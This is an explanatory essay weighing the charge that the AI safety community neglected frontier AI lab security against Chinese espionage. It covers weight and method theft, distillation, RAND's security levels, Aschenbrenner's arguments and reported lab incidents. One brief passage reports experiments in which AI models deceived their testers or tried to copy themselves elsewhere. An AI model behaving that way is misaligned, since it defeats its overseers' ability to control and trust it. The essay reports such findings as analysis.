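# The charge that the AI safety community neglected lab security against Chinese espionage

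## What the charge says and what a spy could take

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable AI models and are known as frontier labs. From 2024, critics argued that these labs were easy targets for Chinese espionage and that the AI safety community had neglected the danger. The fullest version of the charge is that the community did so because it hoped for cooperation with China.

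The AI safety community means the researchers, funders, advocacy groups and lab staff whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. The charge against it combines three claims that need different evidence.

The insecurity claim is that frontier labs could not keep their secrets from the Chinese state. A confirmed theft by that state would be strong evidence for it, as would a successful trial break-in by hired experts using a state's methods. The absence of a known theft is much weaker evidence against it. Many of the national security experts interviewed for RAND (2024), an American research organisation's report on protecting AI models, said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Strong evidence against the claim therefore has to come from examining the labs' defences, for instance from an outside assessment that found a lab able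 to hold off state attackers.

The charge is that the safety community gave too little attention to protecting labs from Chinese espionage, and judging it requires some standard for how much was enough. The useful evidence is dated records of what the community published, funded and lobbied for, since work that began after the critics spoke up doesn't show what the community did before then. The comparison with governments and investors also matters. If they were just as inattentive, the failure was real but not unique to the safety community.

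The motive claim, that the neglect came from a hope of cooperation with China, presupposes that there was neglect. Letters or testimony in which someone played down theft for the sake of talks with Beijing would support it. Evidence that the same people pressed for both talks and better security would weaken it, as would a more ordinary explanation that fitted the facts equally well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a leading critic and former OpenAI researcher, offers an explanation for the labs based on commercial competition, not hopes for diplomacy. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argued that a precaution that slows one lab by 10 per cent hurts it against its rivals, even if the country would gain from every lab adopting it.

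### Whom the critics accuse

People who feared catastrophic risk from AI founded or joined several of the frontier labs. The insecurity claim is about the labs, because they hold the secrets. Independent safety researchers and the foundations that fund them have no frontier models to steal, so they could neglect security only by failing to study it or fund work on it. The motive claim applies most naturally to supporters of engagement, meaning dialogue or negotiation with Chinese researchers and officials about AI risk. Some of these supporters are diplomats or academics who would not count themselves part of the safety community.

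One person can belong to several of these groups. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where she works on US–China competition as well as AI safety. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) warned that American AI companies are vulnerable to hackers and to their own insiders. She also said that worries about trade secrets must not become an excuse for withholding information about the risks of AI. Still, this overlap does not make one group responsible for another's failings. A lab's managers are responsible for its lax passwords, which are not evidence of what a foundation funded or why a scientist went to a meeting in Beijing.

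The critics are a mixed group too. Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security partly for the sake of safety, because he argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to get the technology right. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, starts from national rivalry. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that the labs' current protection of their models was probably insufficient. Both men were describing the labs, so their evidence doesn't by itself support a charge against safety funders or supporters of engagement.

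### Weights, methods and copied abilities

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over months until the model performs well. They are stored in one file, whose size Toner puts at several terabytes for today's leading models, so smuggling it out is difficult but possible. Whoever has a copy can run the model, alter it and build on it, without the research team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. RAND listed only two further requirements: computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the model's architecture, or basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. A single theft is enough, because the lab cannot call the copy back or see what the new owner does with it.

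Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a sentence that an intruder could copy from an internal chat. Toner notes that researchers who change jobs often carry such secrets between companies and countries. Much of that movement is ordinary hiring, so the loss of a method is harder to classify as espionage than the copying of a file.

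The value of such methods is easier to estimate in bulk than one at a time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that extends the earlier work on weights, cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year. A developer who acquired two years' worth of such improvements at once would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same result. The figure is an average over a whole field, though, and a single secret can lose its value within weeks if someone else discovers the same idea.

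Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The method then improves every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model. A spy who had obtained this technique before publication would have gained a way to make each later model much more useful.

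A developer distills a model by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, which requires no break-in. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is over competitors who do it through customer accounts, against the terms of service. Toner says distillation cannot reproduce a whole model but lets a developer shorten or skip parts of the work. She thinks there is too little public evidence to say how much it has helped Chinese companies. The White House was also guarded on this point in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

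Toner would add training data and chip designs to the list of things worth stealing. But most of the argument about the labs is about weights, methods and distillation. A lab that stops one kind of loss may still be highly vulnerable to another.

For high security, RAND recommends limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, although its experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to copy out. A thousand-character note on a training method would take less than a hundredth of a second, and someone would more probably carry it out in their memory. The limit would also do little to prevent distillation, because the company has to send the model's answers to paying customers.

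The same mismatch appears in more basic precautions. A lab can keep its weights on guarded servers and off every laptop, but it can hardly do the same with knowledge that its researchers use all day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their advice on compartments, so that each person knows only part of what the lab knows. Compartments don't protect against a customer who distills the finished model by asking it questions. To catch that customer, the lab has to watch its accounts for suspicious patterns, and the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of distillation spread their requests over many accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Watching customer accounts also doesn't stop a bribed researcher from passing on what they know.

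Closing one route can make another more attractive. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, off the open market. Outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query. But Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that if China wants to know what such a model can do, it then has to steal it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also learn some of the methods behind it.

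### The five security levels

RAND proposed a scale from SL1 to SL5 for rating how well a lab protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, with a rough budget and headcount for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
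| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | A disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine job |
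| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading state's intelligence service on one of its few most important missions |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. An operation by "the Chinese state" could therefore be of either type. A lab at SL4 could answer the insecurity claim well for routine espionage, but not if Beijing made that lab one of its highest priorities.

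RAND defines SL5, its highest security level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them. For SL5, it is enough that someone could plausibly claim this. RAND also judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, so the strongest version of the insecurity claim was then true of every lab, however careful. To blame a particular lab, a critic has to show that it fell short of a level of security it could have achieved.

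A lab may also have more than one level. In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set up a parallel scale for methods. They consider it reasonable for a lab to aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had argued that the methods were the more urgent problem.

### Company, employee or intelligence service

The insecurity claim is about the Chinese state, so it matters whether the state was behind any taking. In September 2026 three US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). But knowing about the distillation is far less than directing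 it. A company that wants a competitive product at a lower price has its own reasons to distil, and the title of the NSA's announcement mentions "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies" but no arm of the government.

An employee may take files to get a better job or start a business, with no intent to help a foreign government. US law treats theft of trade secrets and economic espionage as separate crimes. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of Title 18, doesn't require a foreign state to be involved. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its instrumentality or its agent. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with both.

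Even a theft with no state involvement can support the claim that labs are insecure. Each of RAND's attacker classes includes the capabilities of the classes below it. If one employee can steal a lab's secrets, the lab has probably not reached SL3, and an intelligence service that can bribe, threaten or plant an employee should find the theft no harder. Distillation does not support the same inference, because the lab gave the customer access to the model.

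An intelligence service can also combine methods. Mahmood points out that an insider can tell hackers where to look and then help hide their traces. He also blurs the line between employee and state, arguing that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires any Chinese citizen to cooperate with intelligence work and so leaves Chinese researchers at American labs little choice. The law may be a good reason for a lab to take precautions, but it is poor evidence that anyone has approached a particular researcher or that the researcher agreed. It also doesn't make every theft by a Chinese national an act of the Chinese state, so prosecutors who bring an espionage charge still have to show a link to the state.

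## The critics' argument, step by step

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known case for the insecurity claim in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him; he had earlier written an internal memo criticising its security. The case fills "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive in about 2027 and superintelligence before 2030. His argument has five premises:

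1. The labs' unpublished methods, and later the weights of their best models, will matter more in the contest with China than access to chips.
2. The labs protect these secrets about as well as an ordinary startup protects its software.
3. A determined state can defeat that kind of protection.
4. If China takes the secrets, the United States loses the lead that would have given it time to make superintelligence safe.
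5. No private company can withstand a leading state's full effort without government help.

He concludes that the labs should immediately tighten security against everyday economic espionage and start working with the government on the far stronger defences they will need within a few years. Someone could accept that the labs are insecure and still reject this conclusion, for instance because they think Chinese researchers would soon find the same methods on their own.

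### Methods against chips

Aschenbrenner estimates that better methods multiply training efficiency by about 3.2 each year (half an order of magnitude), which compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he considered that lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

He compares this with the US export controls on advanced chips, which he thinks "perhaps" triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. At the rate of progress he gives, less than a year's worth of stolen methods would cancel out that increase. Suppose a Chinese lab pays three times as much for computing and uses methods two years behind the American ones, which need 10 times as much computing. It then pays 3 × 10 = 30 times as much as an American lab for an equally good model, or three times as much if it steals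 the American methods.

All of these inputs are estimates. The rate of progress has the best support: the study of language models that RAND's researchers cite gives a slightly lower rate, which compounds to a factor of 64 over four years instead of 100. Aschenbrenner does not show how he arrived at the threefold cost of chip controls. The length of the lead is a forecast, and it affects the result most because the advantage grows exponentially with it. In April 2026 Mahmood, himself a critic of lab security, estimated that China's best models were about seven months behind America's. Even if inferior methods caused that whole lag, it would amount to a factor of only about two at Aschenbrenner's rate, less than the factor of three he attributes to chip controls.

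Aschenbrenner thought a secret could do more than multiply the value of a lab's chips. He expected the labs to run short of training text, and thought a Chinese lab without the American solution would be stuck however many chips it had. His precedent comes from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. The next year Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in Heidelberg and had no published figure to check his result against. The German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it.

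This is also why he wanted AGI-level security for methods years before weights. In 2024 nobody had AGI weights to steal, and he thought a stolen copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China. But he believed the labs were already inventing the methods that would produce AGI, and he expected the key ones to leak within 12 to 24 months. Full protection for weights could come a little later, but work on it had to start immediately because secure hardware and data centres take years to build.

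The obvious objection is that Chinese researchers can make the discoveries themselves. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the 2024 forecasts turned out, points to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 worked through problems in steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done a few months earlier. Dubach takes R1 as proof that methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. He also thinks the nuclear comparison is weak, because governments can control the uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb needs, and an algorithm needs no such material. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI, are among the most alarmed critics and believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. But they concede part of the objection in *America's Superintelligence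 Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which describes Chinese labs as genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

Aschenbrenner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that the labs published nearly everything until about 2022, so it was no surprise that others could keep up. Once the labs stopped publishing, he expected the gap between countries to widen unless the secrets leaked. Two years later the gap is seven months, much smaller than he expected. Theft would explain this, but so would independent discovery, hiring or distillation. Mahmood says people should increasingly see China's successes in the context of a state-backed campaign of theft, although he grants that Chinese companies have sometimes competed legitimately.

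### Startups against intelligence services

Aschenbrenner's description of the labs is vivid but mostly undocumented, and it mixes an insider's observations with hearsay. He says that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few barriers between teams. According to him, they kept sensitive material on easily hacked cloud software, talked about their work at parties in San Francisco and left it visible through office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

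He is more persuasive when he compares the labs with quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret mathematical strategies. People at these firms told him an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely. If he is right, much of the weakness was the labs' choice, and they could have corrected it without waiting for Washington.

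Aschenbrenner would accept a 10 per cent slowdown for the sake of security. In his own units, that reduces the value of a two-year lead from a factor of 10 to about 8, whereas theft would eliminate the lead. But this comparison assumes that without the precautions China would take everything at once. If only a twentieth of the progress leaked, a 10 per cent slowdown would reduce the lead by more than the leak would. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much would leak, and he had no measurement of that.

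To show what states can do, Aschenbrenner lists past operations by governments and less capable attackers. They have broken into iPhones with only a phone number, reached an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, altered Google's source code and stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The list is good evidence that a state could get into a startup, but not that China had got into a frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thought that Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. He called this the "saving grace", because the labs only had to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making.

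Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had gone much further in an online post in March 2024. He said he assumed that Chinese spies had "fully penetrated" all the American labs and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. In the passage that Aschenbrenner reproduces, Andreessen supports this assumption with one possible method, bribing cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, but names no incident or source.

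According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, Andreessen was arguing with Vinod Khosla about whether AI companies should keep their research secret. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had defended its decision to publish less. Andreessen declared that the government must therefore nationalise OpenAI, then explained that he was mocking closed development and didn't want the government to intervene at all. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its secrets, but neither he nor Andreessen added any evidence.

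Other critics have nevertheless repeated the remark, though repeating one man's guess adds no evidence for it. Aschenbrenner quoted it in his chapter, and in 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold used its comparison with Swiss cheese in an article.

Andreessen's firm, a16z, drew the opposite conclusion to Aschenbrenner's. Its *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of an interview with Andreessen's business partner, calls secrecy a delusion because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, and recommends open-source AI instead. Employees' nationality doesn't show that any of them have stolen anything. If the trading firms do keep their secrets, it is too early to call secrecy hopeless.

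### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would matter most once AI systems can do AI research. He expects such systems to improve their successors very quickly, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A country one or two years ahead could take an extra six months to check that the resulting systems do what people want, but a country only one or two months ahead would have to rush. He worries most that China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before this process begins, because it could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind.

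He doubts America can stay ahead just by working faster, because he thinks China may be able to build power stations and data centres more quickly. Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same files too, and a stolen superintelligence would give them dangerous weapons even if they never caught up with the United States.

Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that this way of talking helps create the race it describes. The essay uses securitisation theory, which comes from international relations. An issue is securitised when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees, so that extraordinary measures become acceptable. For example, people might expect a country to bomb the launch site of a missile that killed five of its people, but few would expect it to bomb a neighbour's power station whose fumes killed ten of them a year.

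Deogin relies on a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to dangers such as atomic weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that they tended to fail when they treated a danger to everyone as a question of national survival. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's work and six of "humanity". Deogin argues that once a government believes its survival depends on having the best AI, it will race even without a close rival. The United States feared a missile gap that didn't exist and continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed.

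If that is right, a longer lead might not improve safety, because a government that thinks this way would use the extra months to get further ahead. Deogin also sees a danger of war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence, in which case a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack before anyone finishes building it.

In a comment on the essay, Stephen Clare replied that incentives drive the race and that a different story would not remove them. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and thought it too unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. Sears's cases don't settle this disagreement, because the military stakes were much higher for atomic weapons than for the ozone layer. Those stakes may have led states to treat atomic weapons as a national matter, and they could have prevented agreement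 whatever language anyone used.

Deogin objects much less to security itself, and accepts that better cyber-security and limits on the spread of weights can be useful as long as governments pursue them through "normal politics". That would cover background checks and the other precautions that Aschenbrenner thinks companies could take alone. Ordinary politics seems less likely to produce the guarded, isolated data centres that Aschenbrenner wants later.

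The political commentator Richard Hanania had a related worry, that the alarm might prompt China to take AI more seriously. He thinks Chinese officials take many cues from the West. China has no crash programme to breed more intelligent children, for example, and it imprisoned the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies after ethicists in the West protested. If American policymakers came to see AI mainly as a weapon, he expected Beijing to do the same. He therefore wanted the labs to improve their security quietly, and was more optimistic than most about reaching an agreement with China to slow AI down.

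When an interviewer put this to Aschenbrenner, he admitted it was a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Edouard Harris later said that Chinese translations had circulated soon after publication. Silence is therefore less useful now than it might have been in 2024, although the translations don't show that the essay changed anything Beijing did.

### Government help and a government project

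Aschenbrenner lists many measures he thinks it would take to stop espionage by a leading state. Data centres for both training and running models would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, hold security clearances and accept constant monitoring. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence for the United States, or a similar body would regularly try to break in.

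An unnamed security expert told him that even after a full private crash programme, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made this its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10 per cent. One person's estimate is thin support for such a large claim, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports a similar finding from RAND, that stopping theft by a motivated state may be impossible without government assistance.

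The state can help labs in many ways without taking them over. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) proposed tiers of regulation based on risk. The least dangerous models would stay almost unregulated. Developers of riskier ones would have to undergo safety evaluations and disclose more, while the state enforced secrecy around their weights and new methods. For the most dangerous, Arnold wanted government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff and a classification system that treated models as state secrets. He thought a full Manhattan Project might not be necessary.

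Arnold mainly criticized the Trump administration's preference for light regulation and a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to make labs disclose their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold argued that disclosure rules cannot stop spies. That is true, but they do help the public judge a company, and Amodei had offered his plan as a way to manage the risks of AI in general. Arnold himself notes that Amodei had publicly named Chinese industrial espionage as a leading concern, so he is criticizing transparency as too weak a remedy rather than accusing its supporters of ignoring the threat.

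In a later chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts and defends a national project that absorbs the frontier labs by 2027 or 2028. His argument for it depends on more than the premises about security. Dubach lists three further conditions: AI must improve quickly, it must be decisive in war, and people must be able to control it.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the assumption that AGI would arrive soon. If it was more than a decade away, he argued, governments had no need for desperate measures such as nationalising the labs or excluding foreign researchers, and those measures could stifle the work that would make AI safer. The logic still holds, but his reasons for expecting a long wait look weaker now. He thought language models could not reason, citing their poor scores on abstract puzzles. Dubach found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts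 had come true or were on course. On one test of graduate-level science, the best score had risen from about 60 per cent to 94 per cent.

Controlling the models is a more serious difficulty. Dubach cites experiments in which models deceived their testers or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and he thinks this behaviour would be just as dangerous under a government in a hurry. His review also found that the politics had not gone as Aschenbrenner predicted. By the same date the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he expected, and the US government had loosened its export controls. Although Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed, this counts against his forecast of a government project, but not against his view that companies need help.

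A government project would not guarantee secrecy either. Aschenbrenner's own list of thefts includes the 22 million clearance files taken from the US government. The Manhattan Project read its scientists' letters, and Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the Harris brothers accept that no defence can stop everything. They want security good enough to force China into operations large enough for American intelligence to notice, backed by a credible threat of retaliation. They would take most of these precautions with or without a national project.

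### What the critics blame

Most of these critics blame startup culture, commercial pressure or inexperience for weak security. They do not blame hopes for cooperation with China.

| Critic | Whom they accuse | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | The leading American labs | Startup attitudes and commercial interests |
| Harris and Harris | Frontier labs, especially their executives | A "move fast and break things" culture and a failure to appreciate how good state spies are |
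| Arnold | The labs, their lobbyists and policymakers who favour light regulation | The government treats strategic sites as commercial companies |
| Lohn | American AI companies | Many are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage |

A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because they wouldn't be fired for bad security but would lose power if they fell behind in the race. He stressed that he was guessing. Some staff may not have understood the threat. The Washington Times (2024), reporting on an earlier Gladstone investigation, described cavalier attitudes in the industry, and security professionals who did not seem to grasp the risk of foreign espionage.

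The Harris brothers come closer to the motive claim in their podcast interview, where Edouard Harris described two camps that refuse to listen to each other. He said people worried about AI safety think the technology may prove uncontrollable, conclude that everyone must slow down, and then tell themselves "I'm gonna minimize the arguments" that Beijing would lie and cheat to get ahead. He said that national security officials, in turn, decide that no deal with China is possible and that America must race, so they stop thinking about the danger of losing control of AI.

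This is a charge of wishful thinking about whether China would keep an agreement. The full motive claim also requires showing that wishful thinking led people to neglect lab security, and Harris named no person or organisation that had neglected it for that reason. When the conversation turned to lab security, his brother Jeremie blamed competition and described OpenAI as partly a victim of the race between companies.

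Jeremie Harris also recalled that, a couple of years earlier, people concerned with AI policy had told him and his brother Edouard not to use the term AGI with US officials. He called their anxiety understandable but very counterproductive. Edouard had some sympathy, since nobody can take the idea back once officials have started to think of AGI as a weapon. It is difficult to warn a government about the theft of AGI secrets without also telling it that they are worth having. Someone could therefore have kept quiet about espionage because they feared starting an American race, even if they had no particular hopes for Beijing.

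The reaction to Aschenbrenner offers a little evidence about the community's attitudes. Jacobjacob, a commenter on Deogin's essay who agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, thought that in 2016 the community would have shunned anyone who published such a piece. But he objected to its air of belonging to an elite and to what looked like an attempt to make its own forecast come true, not to locking down the labs. Some writers on the safety side have explicitly asked for protection against spies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, for example, discusses guarding technological secrets from Chinese espionage.

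Critics on the left have made nearly the opposite accusation. In February 2024, four months before "Lock Down the Labs", Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* attacked think tanks linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. It said they had used their access to the Biden White House to push a hawkish agenda and present AI as a new arms race. If the article was even partly right, a hope of cooperation with Beijing cannot explain the behaviour of the whole AI safety community, though it might still explain that of some members.

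## What insiders and investigators reported

Much of the case against the labs relies on accounts from people who worked in them. Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the few who have spoken under their own names. Most of the others spoke anonymously to Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' firm.

### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, the year before, he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key methods. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful.

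A few weeks later OpenAI suffered what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed management about security, and management was unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

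OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. By his account, a company lawyer first asked him about his views on AGI, how much security it needed, whether the government should be involved, and whether his team was loyal to the company. OpenAI then searched his files and found that he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for AGI. He says that staff often asked outsiders to comment on safety ideas, and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing the document. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if he had not already been warned over the memo.

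OpenAI told its employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. In July 2024 its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his security concerns, which "did not lead to his separation", but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) included both that denial and a report in The Information that he had allegedly leaked to journalists. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, described the recipients as three researchers. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his account for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

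Both sides agree that OpenAI accused him of a leak, but they disagree about whether the memo made the penalty heavier. The only evidence on that point is his account of a private conversation and a brief denial.

He had an interest in how people saw his dismissal. He also gained financially from his forecasts: Fortune (2025) described how he turned his essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. But that thesis is about the future of AI and hardly depends on whether OpenAI was easy to hack. He says he also gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity rather than sign the non-disclosure agreement required to get it. That makes it harder to dismiss his story as self-serving, though he could still have misjudged the company's motives.

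His testimony is good evidence that an employee warned OpenAI's leaders about foreign spies in 2023. He adds that managers repeatedly called security their top priority but declined to pay for basic measures. His account does not show that any secret reached China. It counts against the claim that the whole safety community neglected security, since he worked on a safety team himself. The objection he describes came from human resources and was about racism, so it does not support the motive claim.

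### The break-in at OpenAI

In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The story, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright.

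OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was a private person, and they knew of nothing linking the break-in to another country's government, so they did not treat the theft as a danger to national security.

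If they were right that the hacker was a private individual, the incident isn't a case of Chinese espionage. It still supports the claim that lab security was weak, because an intelligence service should be able to get into any forum that a private individual can. If they were wrong, they had passed up help from the agency best placed to find out. The hacker didn't reach the models, which is reassuring about weights but much less so about methods, because researchers discuss methods in a forum like this one. The value of the stolen details is unknown.

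The Times connected this break-in with Aschenbrenner's memo and took it to be the incident he had mentioned to Patel, but that may be a mistake. In April 2023, OpenAI's staff heard about the break-in, whereas Patel places Aschenbrenner's arrival just after the superalignment team started, and OpenAI announced that team in July. Aschenbrenner didn't name the incident, and according to a note on Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was not the one he meant. Unless he joined before the team's public launch, OpenAI may have had two serious incidents in 2023, only one of which the Times described.

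Some lab leaders doubted a theft would do much harm yet. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that its latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. She thought it might speed up a bad actor later, but called this speculative. Aschenbrenner had said something similar about GPT-4. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had begun investing in security years before it released ChatGPT.

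### Gladstone's work for the State Department

Gladstone had four people when the US State Department hired it in November 2022. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says it was founded the year before to write reports on AI safety and brief officials. TIME found public records showing that the commission was part of a $250,000 federal contract.

Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on the resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (2024), and consulted more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the labs. The department did not endorse their views, and later told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use.

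In their summary, the three writers warned that poor security raised the risk that someone would steal the most advanced American AI systems and use them against the United States. They called for export controls and a new agency with the power to license AI development. In the same summary, they proposed writing safeguards into international law and creating an international agency to monitor compliance, though they did not name China as a partner.

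The best-known anecdotes come from interviews the Harris brothers gave to The Washington Times in June 2024. Jeremie Harris said lab staff took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. Gladstone had also heard of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision, though the newspaper linked this to the danger of losing control of a model, not to spying.

Edouard Harris told the newspaper that a security official at one of the labs had assured a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern, because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. Jeremie Harris said the official had reasoned that no Chinese model had matched the lab's test scores on public leaderboards, "so therefore they must not have stolen".

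The official's reasoning is poor because an intelligence service has good reason to keep a stolen model off public leaderboards, and a Chinese company might take months to build a new model with a stolen method. The same reasoning would also suggest that DeepSeek's R1 came from theft, since it matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests. Yet Harris and Harris themselves cite R1 as a sign that China is making significant independent progress.

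The story could also have lost qualifications in the retelling, since the official spoke to a colleague, an insider relayed the conversation to Gladstone, and Edouard Harris told the newspaper. At best it shows how one official thought, and the Harris brothers did not say which lab employed him.

In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris added more of what insiders had told them during the earlier investigation. By these accounts, executives at some top labs had shut down researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. Insiders also said that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

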